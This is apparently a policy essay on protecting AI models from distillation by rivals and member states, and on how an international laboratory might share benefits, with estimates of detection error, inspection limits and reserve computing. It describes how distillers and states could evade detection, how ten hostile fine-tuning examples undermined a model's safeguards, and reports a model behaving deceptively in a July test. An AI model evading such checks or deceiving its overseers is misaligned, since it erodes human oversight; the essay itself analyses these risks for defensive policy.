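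According to the security news site CyberInsider, altering responses could mean reducing the depth of reasoning or passing the request to a weaker model, and the agencies would reserve this for high-confidence cases. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that every mistake leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of finding out.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct detections, because distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. Secretly changing an honest customer's outputs is worse than banning them by mistake, because a banned customer knows to complain. It would be safer to reserve secret changes for accounts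 where several independent signs point to distillation.

Those cases would be easier to find if companies shared warnings. A company that sees only its own traffic may not notice a campaign spread across three suppliers. CNAS says that American companies hesitate to share what they see because of antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers. It proposes official guidance that would permit sharing of technical signals, and a common database of hashes (short digital fingerprints) of suspicious prompts. Matching hashes from two suppliers would reveal a campaign without revealing the prompts. Honest customers would lose some privacy, but the answers they receive would not change.

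Detection has interrupted campaigns, but the published cases had already reached hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges. Nobody outside the companies knows how many campaigns they stopped early or missed.

### Limiting the service to narrow tasks

A supplier can also limit its service to one narrow task. A service that only translates, or only reads medical scans, gives a student model little material on programming or weapons. A distiller might copy such a service rather well and still gain only that skill.

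Blocking topics at commercial services has had mixed results. Kimi K3's weakness at browser attacks is consistent with blocking having worked, but Zhipu's model reportedly became good at building attacks anyway. Blocking a skill stops the service from teaching it directly, but the recipient can still develop it in other ways. Related answers can also convey some of the missing skill, as Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment showed.

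A country limited to narrow services loses the benefits of a general-purpose model. If it has only a translation service and a scan reader, it still has no help with its tax software, school lessons or legal backlog. The supplier could offer dozens of separate services, but each one would add to the skills a student model could learn from the outputs, and a programming service would teach one of the most important.

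### What law and contracts can reach

Most suppliers' terms of service forbid using their models' outputs to build a competing model. These terms are hard to enforce in court because American intellectual property law doesn't cover distillation well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is more promising, but Sokhansanj explains that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, a customer who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't break it. Someone who gets round a ban with false accounts or other people's credentials might be breaking it.

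Trade sanctions can reach foreign companies, and IAPS suggests putting distillers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. But according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't treat answers from an API as a controlled export, so an American supplier might still lawfully serve a listed company. CNAS wants the president to close this gap with an emergency order banning such services to named foreign firms.

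A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would have the government identify and punish foreign distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Critics quoted in a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that the bill's definition of extraction relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. They also object that it would create a public list of offenders on evidence that might come largely from the AI companies themselves. They want a narrower offence that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence for every name on the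 list.

A milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on defending against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of threat information.

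A badly drafted law would harm honest researchers. Sokhansanj warns that if the law treated a model's answers as its owner's property, AI companies could block legitimate competitors while still training their own models on everyone else's writing. The proposals also all target outsiders who obtain access by deception. This is a serious limitation for an international laboratory, because a member state would not need to deceive anyone to get access.

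### Whether theory rules out a complete defence

*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of each use, contains a proof that no defence can stop a customer with unlimited authorised requests and unlimited computing. If there are only finitely many possible questions, the customer can ask them all and keep a table of the answers. Otherwise it can train a student from the same family of models as the teacher, and with $N$ answers the gap between the student's measured and true error is at most about

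$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $d$ measures how complex that family is, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $C$ is a constant. As $N$ grows without limit, the student becomes a perfect copy.

The theorem depends mostly on access being unlimited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only twenty tokens, so nobody will ever collect an answer to every prompt. Quadrupling the number of answers only halves the bound, and the student must be able to represent everything the teacher does. The theorem rules out perfect protection against a customer with unlimited access, but it is little help in judging whether a real customer can close half the gap.

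*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) is more hopeful for distillers. It shows that when perfect distillation is possible, on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to get the student's error below $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. If both are set to 1 percent, that is about 460 examples, multiplied by a constant. But the theory lets the distiller examine the teacher itself, so the figure can't be read as a number of API requests.

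*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) examines how much usefulness a supplier gives up when it protects a model by deliberately giving some wrong answers. The model in question sorts inputs into two classes. Under the paper's assumptions, a service that keeps $1-\varepsilon$ of its usefulness can prevent a student trained in the standard way from coming closer than $\varepsilon$ to the true model. For example, a supplier that gives up 5 percent of its accuracy can keep the student at least 5 percent wrong. This defense is a poor choice when customers need the correct answer and the distiller can accept a slightly worse model. The result covers simple classifiers. Suppliers of language models have more room to alter their outputs, because the same correct answer can take many forms.

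### Whether every useful answer also teaches

Jiang argues that any output useful to a legitimate user is also useful for distillation, because both require a good response to a prompt. Jiang bases this claim on one pair of models and does not offer it as a proof.

Text that is useful to a person is not always useful for training a student model. Someone planning a project needs only the answer "85 days", but small students trained on bare answers learned almost nothing. Rewritten reasoning can also inform a reader and still make poor training material. Diao and colleagues' scheme gives every customer good answers that are less useful for training when somebody pools them. A person needs the text to tell them what they wanted to know, but how much a student learns from it depends on what the student can't yet do and how the text is written.

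The rule is much closer to the truth for finished work. None of Jiang's nine defences lowered the student's programming score by more than 3 percent. A customer who pays for a working program must receive one, and a student can learn from it. Even if a student can't learn anything by imitating a correct answer, the answer can be used to mark the student's own attempts. The supplier can therefore reduce how much a student learns from each answer, sometimes by a lot, but any correct answer it sells still gives away information about what is correct.

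### When the customer is a whole country

Consider a member country in which 10 million people each make 10 requests a day. Together they hold 100 million exchanges with the model every day. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February came to about 16 million exchanges, or

$$\frac{16}{100} \times 24 \approx 3.8 \text{ hours}$$

of the country's ordinary use. The alleged Alibaba campaign would take about seven hours.

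Ordinary exchanges are less useful for training than ones a distiller has designed. People ask about recipes and bus times rather than choosing questions that fill gaps in the student model's abilities. A student trained on such conversations may pick up mostly style, as Gudibande and colleagues found. But even if only one exchange in a hundred were worth keeping, the country would still collect 16 million useful ones in 16 days. Its programmers, engineers and doctors would produce most of them, and the records from a modern programming agent are far more instructive than a chat from 2023.

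A government could pool the AI answers its country's users receive by requiring a national internet gateway to keep copies, or by collecting the records of its own ministries, hospitals and universities. This might be legal under its own law, and some of it would be normal record-keeping. Company defences can't detect it, because they are designed to find a suspicious minority among normal customers, and here every account belongs to a real person who asks real questions at a human pace. The pooling happens after the answers arrive, on computers the supplier never sees.

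Identity checks would only confirm that users are who they claim to be. Withholding probabilities and hiding reasoning would still help, because both limit what every answer contains. Linking the randomness across accounts would somewhat reduce what can be learned from ten million people asking similar questions, but would do little to limit what can be learned from the variety of their problems.

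The rest of the protection would have to come from an agreement and from some way of checking it. At a minimum, the agreement would need terms like these:

- The government, its contractors and its internet companies do not store citizens' exchanges in bulk, except for listed purposes such as medical records.
- Nobody trains a general model on the answers, and the agreement defines how narrow a permitted model must be.
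- The country declares the models it trains and lets inspectors test them for the supplier's watermark.
- Inspectors may examine training data and logs at declared computing centres.

The ban on storage would be the hardest to check. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, a full day of the nation's answers is about 400 gigabytes of text, which fits on one ordinary drive. Inspectors would almost certainly fail to find hidden copies, so they would have to look for the training or the finished model.

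Training is also easy to miss if the recipient only wants to imitate the model. Training a 100-billion-weight student on 10 billion tokens takes $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 4,200 chip-hours on chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. One server with eight such chips would finish in about three weeks. An inspection system designed to detect runs of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations would not detect it.

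The finished model is easier to find if the country uses it widely, because serving millions of people takes large computing centres and anyone could collect samples of its output and test them for the watermark. Inspection could therefore work reasonably well against a national rival to the supplier's service, but it would work badly against a model that a few dozen people use inside a weapons laboratory, which might be the more dangerous outcome. The supplier can't rely on a promise to protect weapons skills, and would have to keep them out of the service.

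### Ranking the restrictions

Ranking defences by the ratio of the student's loss to the service's loss can mislead. In Jiang's figures, giving 5 percent wrong answers cut the student's average score by 2.1 percent and the service's by 1.7 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Removing the reasoning cut them by 18.9 and 31.1 percent, a ratio of 0.6. Wrong answers have the higher ratio only because a tiny effect, quite possibly due to chance, is divided by a tiny loss. The ranking below therefore also considers whether the protection is large enough to matter.

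| Restriction, best first | Leak it prevents | Benefit lost | Against a state that pools answers | Confidence in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding token probabilities | The most exact copying | Very little | Still works | High |
| Identity checks and shared detection | Much mass collection by outsiders | Little for most, a lot for people flagged by mistake | Hardly works | Medium |
| Hiding or summarising reasoning | Much in maths if hidden, little if summarised, almost none in programming | The chance to check the working | Still works | Medium |
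| Linking randomness across accounts | Some collection through many accounts | Variety between users | Partly works | Low |
| Narrow services | Most skills outside the permitted task | All other uses | Still works | Medium |
| Antidistillation sampling | A good deal in maths, until distillers adapt | Accuracy and readable reasoning | Uncertain | Low |
| Paraphrasing and wrong answers | Almost nothing | Correct answers | Hardly works | Medium |

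Quotas belong with identity checks because quotas achieve little without them. The table leaves out watermarks and contracts because they don't directly prevent anything. Their value depends on whether anyone inspects for violations and what happens to a country that cheats.

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly certain. The middle could change, because most of the experiments used small models, school or contest maths, and distillers who didn't try very hard. Nobody has published a test of these defences on a frontier model against a well-funded opponent. The order also depends on the customer. For a company with millions of private users, the benefits of detection far outweigh its drawbacks. For a laboratory that supplies governments, narrow services would move up to second place, because a state can pool the answers its citizens receive without looking suspicious, but can't collect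 answers the service never gives.

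## What an international laboratory could share, and whether members would accept it

Besides offering its members an API, an international laboratory could pay them, publish cures, give them specialised software or let them run its models themselves. Dennis and colleagues would begin with low-risk options such as digital infrastructure and health applications. They warn that wider access to general systems can make misuse easier, and that sharing the means of development can bring more competitors to the frontier.

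A member country of 10 million people might have good doctors, few AI engineers and a growing number of deaths from drug-resistant tuberculosis. It might have joined the laboratory to get better medicine. The table lists what the laboratory could give it, in rough order of how much capability each item would give away.

| Form of sharing | What the country gets | Leak | Who can cut it off | What needs inspecting |
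|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Drugs, nurses, clinics | None directly | The laboratory, before each payment | Purchases of AI chips |
| Finished results | A new drug and its trial data | Hints of what is possible | Nobody, once published | Each result, before release |
| Narrow tools | Software that reads chest X-rays | The tool's own skill | Nobody, if hospitals run it themselves | Each tool, before release |
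| Supervised API | A general assistant for doctors and researchers | Selected skills, by distillation | The laboratory and the state where its computers stand | Saved answers, training runs, models in use |
| Weights with a licensed host | The same assistant, run at home and adapted | The whole model, if someone copies it | Whoever controls the keys, until a copy gets out | The host's computers, staff and network |
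| Open weights | Whatever the model can do, given enough chips | The whole model, to everyone | Nobody | Only chips, since the model is public |

### Money and finished results

Money transfers no model skill, and the health ministry can spend it as it sees fit. It could also spend it on AI chips, as it could with income from oil. The amounts might disappoint. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which gives detailed terms for its coalition plan, would reserve 10 percent of the laboratory's equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that train no very large models without permission and attack no member. Half of this would go to countries in equal shares and half according to population. If the laboratory made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, the imaginary country's share would be

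$$\frac{50{,}000}{190} + 50{,}000 \times \frac{10}{8{,}000} \approx 326$$

million dollars a year, or about $33 per person. That would pay for a lot of tuberculosis treatment, but it would be poor compensation for missing out on AI in the rest of the economy. Governments may also doubt that the money will arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

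Hausenloy and colleagues would have their laboratory, MAGIC, start by sharing finished results. It would build narrow systems for particular scientific problems and check each output for safety before releasing it. Suppose it finds a compound that kills resistant tuberculosis and publishes the structure, the method of manufacture and the trial data. Any drug company could then make the compound, and nobody could withdraw the information. Other developers would learn that AI can solve such a problem, but very little about how to build the AI.

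Research on AI itself needs much stricter handling than other results. MAGIC would look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller and safer models, and its designers worry that someone could apply those methods to the largest existing models to make them far more capable. They would therefore vet such research before showing it even to scientists from member countries.

The main weakness of sharing finished results is that the laboratory chooses which problems to work on. It may give drug-resistant tuberculosis low priority, for example, if the disease mostly kills people in poor countries. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* about private developers, whose systems may not suit the languages, values or geography of the people who most need them. An international laboratory would have the same problem unless its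 poorer members had real influence over its research programme.

### Narrow tools and a supervised API

A narrow tool lets the country do some of the work itself. The laboratory could train a small model to read chest X-rays and give hospitals the weights. Clinics could then use it offline, which matters because about a third of the world's people still lack a reliable internet connection. The hospitals would have their own copies of the model, but this is hardly a leak if the laboratory never meant to keep that capability to itself.

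The laboratory would have to be careful about how it made a tool for reading X-rays. If it trained a general model to talk about X-rays, the general skills would still be in the weights, and an engineer could probably recover them. A small model trained only on X-rays would not have those skills. But a narrow model is not necessarily safe. Software that designs proteins to kill bacteria might help someone design a toxin, so the laboratory might reasonably release the X-ray reader and withhold the protein designer.

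An API to a general model would do much more for the tuberculosis programme. Researchers could use it to plan trials and compare bacterial genomes, and programmers could use it to build a system for tracing patients' contacts. But each of these uses would also leave useful answers on the country's computers, and the government could pool those answers. Ho and colleagues write that developers may restrict an API to prevent imitation, but that the restrictions can rule out socially valuable uses. As early as 2023, they thought it might be difficult to protect a widely used model from imitation.

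If an international laboratory charged commercial prices, few people in its poorest member countries could afford access. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in the poorest countries.

### Weights in another country's data centre

Belfield's second option is for the laboratory to send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country instead of running a central API. Belfield expects some members to want the weights themselves, and notes that running the model close to its users can be faster and more efficient. The country with tuberculosis could also keep its patients' records within its borders, and its licensed host could adapt the model to local languages and drug supplies.

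Belfield compares the laboratory to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The arrangements are similar, with production at one site, delivery to licensed sites and inspectors watching for diversion. But sending model weights to a host is more like delivering an enrichment plant than delivering fuel, because a power station has to keep ordering fuel, while a host with the weights can produce answers for as long as it has chips and electricity. The host could produce ten billion tokens of training data without the laboratory seeing a request.

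Even an enrichment plant would be easier to control in one respect, because nobody can copy a hall of centrifuges, while a 4-terabyte file of weights crosses a 10-gigabit network connection in under an hour. But the weights don't come with the training recipe, so the host could run the model without being able to design the next one, much like the owner of black-box centrifuges. Without seals, the host could also retrain the model, and Belfield's inspectors would have to watch for that.

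Limiting the host's network traffic would help against theft. The country needs about 400 gigabytes of outgoing text a day to give each person ten answers. If inspectors capped traffic at that level, an employee who hid the weights in 1 percent of it would need 1,000 days to get 4 terabytes out, and the model would be nearly three years old by then. The cap does little against a government that owns the building and can take the drives.

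Sealed hardware is meant to make the drives useless by keeping the weights encrypted except inside certain chips. These chips check what software they are running and can prove it to an outsider, a process called attestation. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for building such controls into the hardware and backing them with software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, because no single layer deals with every threat. Dennis and colleagues caution that hardware controls still need substantial research.

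Sealing the weights also leaves open who can switch the model off. If the chips stop unless the laboratory renews their permission every month, the country depends on the laboratory as much as an API customer does. If they keep running without renewal, the country has independent possession of the model even though it can't read the weights. The members have to decide which of the two they want, and better encryption won't resolve that.

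### Open weights and shared chips

Once the laboratory publishes a model's weights, it can neither withdraw the model nor enforce its safeguards. But Gomes sees published weights as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity, since they can't train large models themselves. One study that Gomes cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Gomes also warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to smuggled chips, offshore suppliers and unapproved tools that nobody audits.

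That is a good argument for offering members something better than a refusal, but a weaker one for publishing the best model. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. The researchers also succeeded with a closed model, through the supplier's customisation service, so a laboratory would need to be careful about letting API customers or licensed hosts retrain its models. But it could at least close such a service, whereas it couldn't stop people from retraining a model they had downloaded.

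Open weights might also help the tuberculosis programme less than an API would. The country would need to buy and run the chips and find engineers to adapt the model, and it lacks engineers. The laboratory could still publish models a few years after training them, when richer members are using newer ones. Under Forethought's plan, releasing a model's weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

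Sharing chips, training data or methods goes further still, because these are used to develop models. Dennis and colleagues point out that each is of limited value without the others. A country given chips but no experienced researchers would not become a frontier developer, though it could run any model it managed to obtain.

### What existing proposals would share

MAGIC would move to general systems only after judging them safe. Its designers expect member states to deploy these systems but don't choose between an API and local copies of the weights. They argue for dividing the profits fairly. They would open the moratorium to as many countries as possible but admit far fewer to the most advanced research.

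*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI, aims for a stable arrangement that lasts at least 20 years and that countries coordinate rather than have imposed on them. Every form of sharing is harder over such a long period. A country of 10 million people that saved 1% of its API exchanges would collect about 7 billion in 20 years. The agreement would also have to survive several changes of government in every member state.

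*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI applications that are safe. This largely avoids the leak, because the world already has those applications. However, the country with tuberculosis would get only the help today's models can give.

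Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues describe the proposal as an alliance of countries that would commit to safe development, keep high-risk frontier models from non-members, and attract members by offering a share of the benefits. Forethought's plan would also reward members, by letting them buy advanced chips, and countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

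In all these schemes, a share of the benefits is part of what countries get in return for cooperating. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will participate only if they get such a share. If enough of them refuse the terms, the laboratory loses its monopoly, however well it protects its outputs.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. They warn that if a country builds its economy on a shared service, the supplier may threaten to withdraw it to extract concessions. Even a supplier with no such intention can cause harm by breaking its promise.

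In June 2026, America's allies learned how quickly they could lose access to an AI model. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts that on 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, which could help them find flaws in critical software before attackers did. The organisations lost access ten days later.

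The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

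Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the department restored access in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that it could supply the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

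The government was concerned that users could get round Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking skills. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey call the official reason overstated. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner. The dispute made little difference to the European users, because the order had nothing to do with their conduct.

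The legal basis for the June letter should worry a country that relies on a contract. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of software as an export, and businesses had relied on this for years. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, but the letter was written as if the department already had it. An international laboratory with its computers in the United States could receive a similar letter unless a treaty prevented it.

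The interruption lasted less than three weeks. An interruption of that length in fuel deliveries would hardly have affected a nuclear power station, because a typical reactor goes one to two years between refuellings, but a hospital that used Fable to check prescriptions would have been affected on the first morning.

### Article IV and the fuel bank

The nuclear system gives countries that buy fuel two kinds of reassurance, the first of which is legal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article IV recognises their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Iran has long insisted that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, while the United States has denied that the treaty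 guarantees a right to enrich.

The second reassurance is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A country that buys from the bank can keep whatever right to enrich uranium it believes it has, but it has one less reason to use that right. The IAEA owns the fuel, so an eligible customer doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government that originally supplied it.

A monopoly on frontier AI would be a worse deal for members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have to accept an outright ban on training large models in exchange for a service that could stop overnight. Many countries already resent the treaty for dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear powers, according to Dennis and colleagues, and it at least left them the right to build their own civilian nuclear industry.

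The severity of the AI version would depend on where the ban begins. Forethought would require permission only for training runs above $10^{27}$ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that to train. A country with similar chips and methods could therefore legally stay near today's frontier. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of $10^{24}$, a thousand times lower. Governments would accept the higher limit much more easily, but it would also let a member that had distilled the laboratory's models build on them extensively.

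### What a guarantee of AI service could consist of

A country can stockpile reactor fuel because it knows what the reactor will need, but it can't stockpile answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. It could stockpile finished products, such as software, drug designs and narrow tools that run on its own computers. For everything else, it would need a working model that its usual supplier couldn't switch off, and chips to run it.

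The closest equivalent of the fuel bank would be a reserve computing centre in a neutral country, with a copy of a slightly older model and enough chips to serve members in an emergency. It would deliver answers instead of weights, since a country that received the weights once would have them for good. For the imaginary country's 10 million people, each making ten requests a day, a model with 100 billion weights would need roughly

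$$\frac{10^7 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{11}}{86{,}400 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 580$$

chips. The top line multiplies people, requests, tokens per answer and operations per token, and the bottom line is the work that one chip does in a day. The real number would be several times higher, because demand peaks at certain hours and chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Software agents would raise it again. Still, a reserve that covered only hospitals and other essential services would fit in a small data centre.

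The reserve would need a lock that no single government could open or keep shut. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing for dividing encrypted weights among its nine founding members, and the same method could protect the key to a reserve. It hides a secret number $s$ in a formula with random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

Each holder receives the value of $f$ at a different point. Any $k$ holders can work out the formula and recover $s$, while a smaller group learns nothing about $s$. With $k=2$, the graph of $f$ is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Working systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a smaller group can't narrow down the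 answer. If nine governments held shares and $k$ were six, any three could refuse without blocking the reserve.

Stopping the service is harder to arrange. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, so that they could halt an AI that had become dangerous. But a switch that makes the laboratory safer makes its service less dependable. If any of nine governments could act alone, and each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of an interruption would be

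$$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 17\%$$

a year. Requiring six governments to agree would make interruptions much rarer, but it might also leave a dangerous model running while diplomats telephoned each other.

The laboratory could ease this conflict by guaranteeing a level of service instead of a particular model. A single government could suspend the newest model at once, but the laboratory would have to replace it with its predecessor. Withdrawing the previous model too would require a large majority, a reason listed in the treaty and a period of notice. Something similar happened by accident in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable and Mythos but kept the older Claude models.

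A guarantee on these terms would probably satisfy a health ministry. The laboratory would have to protect another copy of the weights, though an older one. The country would still have no say in how the model behaves, what values it expresses or which languages it handles well, and those matter a great deal to governments that want self-determination.

### Building jointly instead

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized countries pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models together. On its own, a country such as Sweden can adopt foreign models and accept that another state controls them, or it can hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. In a joint project, each country would be sure of access to the models and have a say in training and testing them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider that say more important than access, because access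 alone does not make a model safe. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5, the model Europe had been anxious to regain, behaved deceptively in a test in July.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries benefit from sharing the cost of training because it is huge and they pay it only once. Each could then run the finished model on its own computers for its own citizens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) adds that partners could pool specialised data and the work of cleaning and labelling it. The country with tuberculosis might contribute X-rays and treatment records, and would have reason to insist that the model read them well.

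A partnership would face considerable obstacles. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would produce no chips. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of them at the scale of the largest models. The OECD article also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

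The more fundamental objection is that a partnership would spread what a single laboratory is supposed to contain. Every partner that ran the model at home would have its own copy, and engineers who returned to their own countries would take the methods with them. Dennis and colleagues report the concern that adding frontier developers pressures all of them to cut back on safety testing. They also cite research suggesting that a country that gets close to the leader may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

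How serious this is depends on the alternative. If the world had agreed on a single laboratory, a second one would break the agreement. But several American and Chinese companies are already competing, and a partnership of democracies would add one more developer. Its members would also find it hard to continue alone. A small country that left with a copy of the weights would have a model but too few chips to train the next, so more countries would gain a model than would gain the ability to develop one.

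The possibility of a partnership might improve the terms of a single laboratory, even if the partnership were never built. Forethought lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance, among the reasons the United States might agree to share. Belfield makes a similar point about the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies are indispensable to making advanced chips. Those countries could demand a reserve, a vote or a copy of the weights. The country with tuberculosis makes no chips, so it would have to rely on them to ask for terms that covered everyone.
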